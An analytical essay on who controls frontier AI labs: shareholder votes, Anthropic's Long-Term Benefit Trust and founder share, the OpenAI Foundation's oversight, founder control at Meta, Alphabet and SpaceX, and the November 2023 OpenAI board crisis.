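The proposals in the table were non-binding requests for reports, reviews or a change to a committee's duties, so a board could have declined them even after losing the vote. None would have delayed or restricted a particular AI model. The proposal closest to Amazon's own choices about AI concerned whether the company's AI sales matched its published principles for responsible use. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists it as omitted from the ballot.

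Companies gained more freedom to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot in 2026, when the SEC's staff stopped reviewing decisions to exclude them. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. The SEC's staff agreed in five cases, the sponsors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Some investors campaigned against the directors they held responsible, including Jonathan Rubinstein (PRI, *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*). This was a more direct threat than another proposal because it put a board seat at risk, but Amazon (2026) reported that shareholders had elected its nominees.

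No director at the four companies is known to have lost a seat over AI. The strongest shareholder opposition was to John Elkann at Meta, who would have received only 44.6 percent of the vote in 2026 without Zuckerberg's votes. Elkann had missed more than a quarter of board and committee meetings the year before, which is a likelier reason for the opposition than AI.

The votes may understate investors' influence, because a board can make concessions to avoid an embarrassing result. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it in 2026 when opposing the proposal for formal oversight of AI. The committee met once in 2025, and there is no evidence that it changed a decision about a model. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which Microsoft settled with the National Legal and Policy Center,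 a conservative group, and agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027. At the time, the SEC was proposing to abolish the federal rule behind that right.

The number of votes on shareholder proposals at American companies has already fallen, from 627 in the year to June 2024 to 334 in the year to June 2026 (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026, *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*). Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on December 8, 2026 on a proposal about the misuse of its AI and cloud services. Its backers hold more than $300 million of stock, almost four times as much as the group that filed it in 2025, but still a tiny fraction of the company.

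### Whether only shareholders should vote

*Shareholder Democracy and the Curious Turn Toward Board Primacy* (Hayden and Bodie, 2010) distinguishes between how closely a board follows its voters' wishes and who those voters are. Bebchuk wants boards to be more responsive but would still let only shareholders vote. Some of his opponents, such as the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, would also let only shareholders vote but want boards to be less responsive. They argue that a large business needs a central authority whose decisions others can't constantly reopen.

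The usual justification is that shareholders receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Employees, lenders and suppliers have contracts that fix what they are owed, so shareholders have the best reason to increase the total. Hayden and Bodie object that employees also depend on what is left, especially if their skills are worth more to their present employer than to any other. They also call the argument circular, because it doesn't explain why shareholders alone should be entitled to the remainder.

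Shareholders don't all want the same thing either. Hayden and Bodie, in *Reconstructing the Corporation*, cite sovereign wealth funds, employees who own stock, and investors who have hedged against a fall in the share price as examples. At an AI lab, a shareholder may also sell the lab computing power, and so profit from faster training even if the share price falls.

The justification has another gap when applied to safety decisions. If an AI system harms strangers and the company never has to compensate them, the harm doesn't reduce what is left for shareholders, so a board that acted only in its shareholders' financial interests would have no reason to prevent it.

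Hayden and Bodie suggest that companies consider treating other groups more like shareholders, instead of reducing shareholders' power too. Defenders of the present system reply that a mixed electorate would quarrel and might be unable to reach a stable decision. Suppose three groups with equal votes are choosing a chief executive. Investors rank the candidates A, B, C; employees rank them B, C, A; and representatives of the public rank them C, A, B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whoever wins, a majority would rather have someone else, so the result depends on the order in which the votes take place.

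This can't happen if everyone judges candidates by the same measure, such as their effect on the share price. But since shareholders already disagree about much else, Hayden and Bodie see little reason to think the problem begins only when other groups get a vote. They also say the argument misapplies the theorem it rests on, economist Kenneth Arrow's result about combining people's preferences.

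Bainbridge's warning that managers could play the groups off against each other is harder to dismiss, because it resembles a warning from selectorate theory. A chief executive who needs half the votes and can seek them from investors, employees or the public has more possible coalitions to choose from. If investors object to a reckless release, the chief executive might make up the lost votes by promising employees more stock.

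It is also unclear how many votes each group should have. A lab could measure investors' stakes by their shares and count its employees from the payroll. But there is no list of the people a dangerous AI system might harm, and many of them may live in other countries or not yet be born. They could influence a lab's board only if someone else voted on their behalf.

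## The case for a small independent body that picks the directors

A few trustees could vote at a lab's annual meeting on behalf of the people its AI might harm, who have no vote there. When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it made the economic argument that customers, workers and suppliers can demand terms that account for the burdens of dealing with a company, whereas the general public has no contract to negotiate. The more a company's decisions affect the public, the less Anthropic expects the public to benefit from the usual arrangement, in which directors answer only to stockholders. It thought AI's effects on the public might be larger than any before, and pointed out that the kinds of laws that restrain other hazardous industries had not caught up with AI.

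Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme risks and leave ordinary business alone. It expected them, for example, to make sure that the leadership tests future models for catastrophic dangers even if a competitor gets to market first.

### Why having no stake might matter

There are two ways an independent body could escape the loyalty that selectorate theory describes. Members who receive no private goods have nothing to lose under a new leader. And if the company's leader does not choose the members, a new leader cannot drop them.

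Members of a small body also have more reason to inform themselves before voting, because each member's vote is far more likely to decide the outcome than a small shareholder's. On a body of five that decides by majority, each member has the deciding vote whenever the other four split evenly. If those four vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, that happens three times in eight.

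But selectorate theory also implies that a leader is most secure in power with a few supporters who are easy to replace, and the members of a small independent body could be such supporters. Such a body makes a leader more accountable only if the leader cannot reward or replace its members, so the case for it depends heavily on the rules about how members are appointed and what money they can receive.

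### How Anthropic's trust works

A special class of stock, Class T, lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the plan as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust elected four of them, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a summary by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

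Anthropic changed its share structure before selling stock to the public, but the trust kept its power to choose a majority of the directors. In September 2026 the company merged the trust's 1,000 shares into a single share with no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A separate founders' share controls the election of the other directors. The offering closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

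Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they make the decision themselves. Terms last one year so that trustees regularly reconsider their colleagues. Trustees hold no equity and do not share in the company's profits, and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service.

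The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the original five who remained in October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

The trustees have no authority over the company's strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they thought a planned model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it and ask the directors they had elected to stop the release. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them. These steps take time, so the trustees need to hear about a release well in advance.

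The company must notify the trust before taking certain steps, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Neither loops nor Morley and colleagues mention a duty to notify the trustees before every release. The trustees can also request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may refuse if complying would compromise customers' confidential information or take clearly unreasonable effort. Trustees can therefore ask about a model they know is coming, but this is a weaker safeguard than a fixed duty to tell them.

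### Three trustees and four directors

The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know the trustees' exact voting rules. If the trustees decide by majority and all of them vote, three votes are enough, whether the trust has five members or four. Three trustees could therefore choose four of the seven directors, and those four could dismiss the chief executive by simple majority.

On October 7, 2026, however, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, whom loops identifies by elimination. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

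A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei could have split this board three to three and failed. The chief executive normally breaks ties, but not when he has a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own job. If he did not vote at all, the trust's directors could have won three to two. The trust had made it harder for its directors to act by leaving a seat empty, but it could fill the seat at any time.

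A vacancy on the trust itself also helps the chief executive. With all five trustees in place, he must keep three from turning against him, but with only four, two friendly trustees are enough for a tie.

Unpublished agreements could change these numbers. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either 61 percent of the directors or the investors' representative to approve certain decisions. On a board of seven, 61 percent means five directors, one more than the trust elects. The list of decisions was secret, so it is unclear whether it included dismissing the chief executive. The current charter has no such rule, but it refers to a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint.

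### What the overseers still have to lose

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was a trustee until August 2026, when he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The ban on owning stock did not prevent this move. There is no evidence that the prospect of the job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But the remaining trustees now know that such a move is possible, and a job after a trustee's term can reward loyalty just as well as stock during it. A rule against working for the company for several years after leaving the trust would mostly fix this.

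Stubbs has a more ordinary connection to Anthropic. As an adviser on AI at Harvard, Stubbs helped staff and students get access to Claude and other leading models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The access benefited the university, which could also buy models from other companies, so it gives Anthropic little hold over Stubbs personally.

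Trustees may also value seeing an important technology up close. Bernanke, for example, will contribute to Anthropic's economic research. A trustee who fell out with the company's leaders might keep the seat but lose much of this involvement. The other trustees might also prefer someone easier to work with at the annual reappointment.

Having even a little to lose by turning against the leader can make patient overseers much easier to keep loyal. The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of the effect, though its numbers are invented. Suppose that overseers who turn against the leader expect to lose only a tenth of their satisfaction in each later period. With d at 0.5, the leader must spend 83 percent of all resources to keep them loyal, compared with 34 percent for four ordinary supporters from a pool of 1,000. With d at 0.9, the leader must spend 28 percent on the overseers and about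 2 percent on the ordinary supporters. Independence makes a big difference in both cases, but patient overseers still leave most of the resources at the leader's discretion.

The directors' finances are a separate problem, because the directors vote on whether to keep the chief executive. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, but does not say the same about the directors they elect. The company has noted that corporations often pay directors in stock to align their interests with those of stockholders. Disinterested trustees could still elect a director who holds a lot of stock and could gain from a hasty release. But directors like Hastings and Narasimhan have had successful careers elsewhere and probably don't much fear losing a board seat.

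Trustees who cannot be bought may still fail to recognize a bad safety decision. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, but the four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

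### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI also has a body that appoints directors, but that body is much less separate from the board. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove every director of the for-profit company. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

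This overlap makes the Foundation a weak check on the company's board. If most of the company's directors want to keep the chief executive, most of the Foundation's directors probably do too. To replace the company's board, they would have to remove themselves. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, selected the current board. If so, its members have more reason to feel loyal to Altman than Anthropic's trustees have to feel loyal to Amodei.

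The Foundation has another power that Anthropic's trust lacks. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions and halt the release of a model. A veto doesn't require finding a new chief executive or risk a staff revolt, so it is a more practical response to a single dangerous release than dismissal. But it doesn't make the leader accountable the way a threat of dismissal does, because a chief executive who proposes one reckless release after another might have them all blocked and still keep the job.

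### Two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the restructuring because they protect the assets of charities. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with them that the Foundation would keep the safety committee and its power to halt a release, and that the committee's chair would not sit on the company's board. On safety and security matters, the company's directors would consider only the company's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

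Both attorneys general are elected, so they answer to the public, unlike the trustees or the Foundation's directors. They could go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments, but that would be slow, and they have many other duties. They are therefore better placed to protect the structure than to judge a particular model.

They could also agree to relax the terms. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay less for a company whose directors can disregard their interests. In June 2026 Fried said it would not be surprising if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Some critics worry about OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried considers the removal unimportant as long as the commitments and the veto remain.

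No public official has a comparable role in Anthropic's trust. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. Both might well sue trustees who neglected investors, but they have less reason to sue those who neglected the public.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that a large majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, saw this as a serious weakness, especially because Anthropic had not published how large the majority had to be. If a few big investors held most of the votes, they could abolish the trust whenever it opposed them. The threat of abolition alone might keep trustees from doing anything investors disliked.

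Some details have since become public, but the accounts vary in reliability. The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries against documents. The later rows rely on loops's reading of the charter and Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

| Date | What it took to overrule the trust |
|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2025 | 75% of the voting power, or a second route involving majorities of the founders' and preferred stock |
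| From November 2025 | 85% of the voting power, or a second route involving 75% of the founders' voting common stock |
| October 7, 2026 | No route in the charter without the trust's consent |
| Prospectus of October 26, 2026 | The founders and employees acting together |

The first two rows suggest that Anthropic made the trust harder to overrule once it could elect a majority of the board. This matches the company's stated plan to make changes easy while the trust was new and harder as the technology became more powerful. The third row doesn't necessarily mean that nobody could overrule the trust in early October 2026; loops presumes that a large majority of stockholders could still dissolve it under the unpublished trust agreement.

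The fear that Amazon and Google would vote to abolish the trust now looks less justified. Lichtenberg reports that their class of stock has no votes except where the law requires them. Investors who buy shares on the stock market have votes, but cannot outvote the founders.

The bigger concern is now inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. For the public offering, Anthropic created a class of stock for employees other than the founders, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Before the prospectus came out, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these planned votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

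If that is right, the new arrangement differs from a check by investors. Suppose three trustees decided to remove the chief executive. The people who could overrule them would be the chief executive, six co-founders and the staff who work for them. Under the 85 percent rule, by contrast, someone with 50.1 percent of the votes would still have needed about 70 percent of the rest. The employees could be an obstacle to the founders, since many may care about safety and there are too many to win over one by one. But unlike the trustees, they depend on the company's leaders for pay and promotion.

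### Who should restrain the trustees

Fried thinks the trust is better because it can be overruled. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and no outsider can vote them out. They might become careless or pursue a cause of their own. If trustees could lose their powers, Fried expects they would push the company in a safer direction but back down if investors strongly objected.

AI Lab Watch expects much the same behavior and sees it as the problem, because the trust matters most when safety conflicts with profit. How serious this is depends on how large a majority shareholders need to overrule the trust. If they needed 85 percent of the votes, the trustees could act against the wishes of most investors as long as holders of a little more than 15 percent didn't vote to overrule them. If a bare majority were enough, the trust would add little to ordinary shareholder control.

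Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, compare Anthropic and OpenAI with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Gioino reports that the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it independent directors, who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

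In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

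Fried and Reiter conclude that people appointed to protect a mission can harm investors and the mission at the same time. They see this pattern in the failure of OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board, and prefer Anthropic's structure because investors can end the trust and the trust elects only a majority of the directors. Gioino's article appeared in June 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, so their argument may need revising if founders and employees can now overrule the trust.

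Gioino counts only three companies that have tried such an arrangement, which is too few to show that it usually fails. The fall in Unilever's market value is also hard to attribute to the ice cream dispute alone, since investors reacted badly to the company's attempt to buy a large consumer health business in January 2022. Ben & Jerry's independent directors were in a weaker position than Anthropic's trustees. They could make decisions about the brand's social mission, but Unilever owned the business and could dismiss its chief executive. Anthropic's trustees elect most of the board that decides whether the chief executive stays, so an unhappy investor would find them harder to bypass, but they have never had to use that power against the founders.

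## The case for founder control

The case for founder control is that a leader whom investors cannot remove can make an expensive safety decision and keep the job.

Suppose a lab could make a new model safer by delaying it for three months. The delay would cost shareholders $10 billion in lost profit but lower the chance of a disastrous accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost shareholders $500 billion and the public another $3 trillion. On average, the delay saves shareholders only $5 billion, so they have a financial reason to oppose it. But it also saves the public $30 billion, so it is well worth doing. Shareholders don't bear the public's losses because they can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. If they could dismiss the chief executive, they might do so for choosing the delay.

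A founder may also lose little personally. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company. In the example, a founder with that stake would lose $70 million from the delay, or only $14 million after giving away 80 percent of the stock, as each co-founder has pledged to do. Critics of unequal voting often complain that controlling founders bear only a small part of the cost of their bad business decisions, but the same gap between votes and wealth makes it easier for founders to make good safety decisions that hurt the business.

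Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and reduce the value of their shares, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Earlier in 2026, the company risked losing business by refusing to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, as *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes. But Anthropic was a private company when it refused, and its founders did not yet have the special share that now protects them. The episode shows that a lab's leaders may take such a risk, but not that they need founder control to do so.

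### The freedom to be careless

One objection is that a founder whom nobody can remove is equally free to ignore safety. In the example, the founder could reject the delay without risking their job, and no one could overrule the decision if they had underestimated the danger.

Meta's record on children's safety supports this objection. The company for years resisted activist shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings (The Jerusalem Post). In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement over teenagers' mental health and social media that could cost up to $18.59 billion over ten years, though some payments depend on future conditions (Libbey, 2026, *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*). Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, so other shareholders would bear about $16 billion of the maximum. Shareholders with more power might not have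 made Meta act sooner, but Zuckerberg is still in charge, which shows that a controlling founder can survive a very expensive dispute over safety.

Anthropic's founders may care more about safety than most executives, but it is unclear how much profit they would give up for it. Mowshowitz thinks the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement, and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build its successors. A company trying to sell shares has good reason to sound commercial, so the prospectus may understate the founders' commitment. But if Anthropic would fall behind by slowing down alone, competition limits what its founders can do even though shareholders cannot dismiss them.

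### Anthropic's Class F share

The founders' votes come from a single Class F share, which gives no claim on the company's profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose.

Seven co-founders own the share through a company called the Founder LLC. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company sometimes calls him a co-founder, but he has no say in how the share is voted.

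Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can decide how to cast its votes. Those votes outnumber everyone else's combined, so four people can decide almost any shareholder vote. Anthropic warns in the filing that holders of Class A stock, the kind it sold to the public, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter."

Public shareholders do matter if the founders cannot form a majority, because the Class F votes then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. If Class A holders favor a proposal by 60 percent to 40, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this could happen only if someone abstained or the group shrank to an even number.

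Selling more stock does not dilute the founders' votes, because the Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the total votes instead of a fixed number. If all other shares have 1,000 votes, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic issues enough stock to double the other votes to 2,000, the Class F share rises to about 2,008. This helps founders whose company may need to keep raising money for computing power. Their control also depends almost not at all on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say over the share.

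The Class F share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, departures can concentrate control further. With five members left, three could decide the vote, and with three left, two could. Dina reports that the founders can also name successors in ranked order and keep the names confidential. Public shareholders may therefore not know who is next in line.

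According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the share lapses. Public shareholders would then have real influence over the seats that the trust does not fill, but would have to wait up to three years to vote on any particular director.

The founders can make it harder for the trust's directors to dismiss Dario Amodei, but they cannot prevent it. On a full board of seven, if the three directors the founders control support him, he needs the support of only one of the trust's four directors to keep his job.

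Amodei also depends on the other founders. If four of them turned against him, they could in time replace the three directors the founders control, and the new directors would need only one of the trust's directors to help dismiss him. To prevent this, he needs the support of three of his six co-founders. Under selectorate theory, this would count as fairly strong accountability, because he needs half of the pool and a rival would struggle to find substitutes. But the seven left OpenAI to found Anthropic and have stayed united since, so friendship and shared beliefs may keep his co-founders loyal even without private goods.

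### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The founders of three other companies with major AI labs also have special voting power, but they share it with fewer people.

| Company | Who controls shareholder votes | Who could dismiss the head of its AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.6% of the votes | Zuckerberg, as chief executive |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have more than half of the votes | The chief executive, who answers to the board that Page and Brin can elect |
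| SpaceX | Mainly Elon Musk | Musk, as chief executive |
| Anthropic | Any four of seven co-founders, except in electing the trust's directors | A majority of the board, whose seven members include four chosen by the trust |

Zuckerberg can elect all of Meta's directors without anyone else's vote (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). The board could formally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect a new board to reinstate him. Anyone else who runs Meta's AI work is much less secure, because Zuckerberg can remove them for being too reckless, too cautious or too slow.

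Page and Brin control Alphabet together, but neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed. They no longer manage the company. If the head of Google DeepMind made a bad safety decision, the chief executive could act first, then the board, then the founders. More people have a chance to correct a mistake than at Meta, but they could also overrule a costly precaution.

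SpaceX owns xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The Jerusalem Post describes SpaceX's offering as concentrating power with Musk, whereas Anthropic spreads control among several founders. Since Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, opponents of a dangerous decision he supported would have to restrain him, not just persuade him to replace a subordinate.

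Founders control slightly more of the vote in practice than their official percentages, because many small shareholders do not vote. Based on estimates of outside support, Zuckerberg cast about 69 percent of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting. At Alphabet, shares with ten votes each accounted for about two thirds of the votes.

Unlike Anthropic's Class F share, Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares lose influence when the company issues more voting stock. But in October 2026 he was still far from losing his majority. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before that happened. The votes listed for Zuckerberg's holding companies in Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) imply that Meta would have had to issue roughly 1.2 billion new one-vote shares to end his majority.

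Meta nevertheless decided to create Class C shares, which have no votes. It can use them to pay employees, buy other companies and raise money for AI without weakening Zuckerberg's control. The change takes effect on January 19, 2027, when every existing share will entitle its owner to one Class C share. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his new shares freely, but for each additional one he sells, he must give up a voting share. If the new shares are worth about as much as the old ones, selling that fifth would reduce his stake from 13.4 percent to about 12.1 percent, and he would keep all his votes.

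A committee of independent directors spent months negotiating the plan with Zuckerberg. They asked for terms that would eventually end his special voting power, but he refused, and at one point they discussed resigning. They secured the limits on his sales, which Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes, and then unanimously recommended the plan. So directors who owe their seats to a founder can still win concessions, but these directors did not win the one that would have made him removable.

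### How outside shareholders have voted

Zuckerberg's holding companies, with about 56 percent of the votes, approved the Class C shares by written consent on October 20. Meta's other shareholders received a notice but could not vote.

Shareholders had been able to vote on a similar plan in 2016. According to Libbey, investors with no personal interest in the plan voted more than 70 percent of their shares against it. Zuckerberg's votes carried it anyway. Shareholders sued, and the company, then called Facebook, dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial.

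At Google in 2012, more than 85 percent of the Class A votes cast opposed a plan for non-voting shares, but the founders carried that vote too. Google settled the resulting lawsuit by promising some extra protections and possible compensation, and issued the shares in 2014. The strong outside support for equal voting rights at both companies in 2026 suggests that opinion has not softened.

Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that union pension funds and other investors have sued in Delaware to stop Meta's latest plan. The Facebook case shows that the threat of a trial can stop a founder when a vote cannot. But these lawsuits concern whether a founder has treated other investors fairly, so they would not give shareholders a way to stop the release of a dangerous model.

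The votes also do not show that investors would use equal voting rights to demand safety. Most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet opposed the AI proposals discussed earlier, including those that asked only for a report. Many may want more votes simply to influence how the founders spend the companies' money.

### Why good returns do not show that founder control is safe

Founders can increasingly obtain special voting rights despite investors' objections. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Among all companies going public, the share was 41 percent, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

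These companies have often rewarded their investors. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference. The founders of a very promising company can insist on keeping control because investors will buy the stock anyway, so these companies might have done just as well with equal votes.

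Returns are an even weaker measure of safety, because a share price need not reflect harm to third parties. In the earlier example, delaying a dangerous model was good for the public and bad for shareholders, so a founder who did so would look worse by Ritter's measure. Three years is also too short to detect rare disasters. A company with a 1 percent chance each year of causing one has a 97 percent chance of causing none in its first three years.

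### Millions of new shareholders, four deciding votes

Anthropic's public offering shows why the number of shareholders can be a misleading guide to accountability. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic, and set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors. If individuals bought that whole allotment and took an average of 100 shares each, about two million people joined the nominal selectorate. It still takes four people to decide most shareholder votes at Anthropic, while one person can decide most votes at Meta regardless of how many people buy the stock.

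In selectorate theory, a wide pool of possible supporters protects the leader. The new shareholders barely widen that pool, because they cannot replace a founder in the Founder LLC and are very unlikely to become directors.

The offering helps Anthropic's leaders in a simpler way, by giving them more money without adding anyone whose support they need. In the theory's terms, R rises while W and the relevant S stay the same. In the earlier illustration, slack is a fixed share of resources for any given W and S, so doubling resources would double slack. Anthropic's leaders could use the extra slack to pay for a long delay or to survive the consequences of a reckless release.

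Zuckerberg's position is more extreme because he needs no other shareholder's vote and can replace any director who opposes him. But he still needs engineers to build the models and investors to buy new stock, and both can refuse. If only votes mattered, he would have no essential supporters and could spend all of Meta's resources as he chose.

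## Whose support a lab's leader really needs: OpenAI in November 2023

Engineers and investors can refuse to cooperate with whoever controls the votes, and at OpenAI in November 2023 they did. On November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Neither the staff nor Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a vote in these decisions.

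Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left. Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the organization's charitable purpose, and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. When the case went to trial in spring 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whose account of 2023 was right. Some witnesses also had a lot of money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, valued his share of the company at about $7 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

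### Waiting for a different board

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. The board had nine directors at the start of the year. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies, left in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in July. The remaining six directors did not fill the empty seats.

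Six directors remained. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, worked for the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

Sutskever had been thinking about ousting Altman for at least a year, and the departures gave him the opportunity. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that removing Altman had not been feasible earlier, and that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

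The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if Altman heard about them. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

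Toner testified that the process began with an approach from Sutskever. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley similarly said that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them, and that this worried them at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

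On November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the decision to dismiss Altman. They told him by video call the next day and removed Brockman from the board. The public announcement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples.

### Five days without a settled leader

The board had expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours, as Giles (2023) reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*. McCauley testified that the directors heard Brockman and Altman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup."

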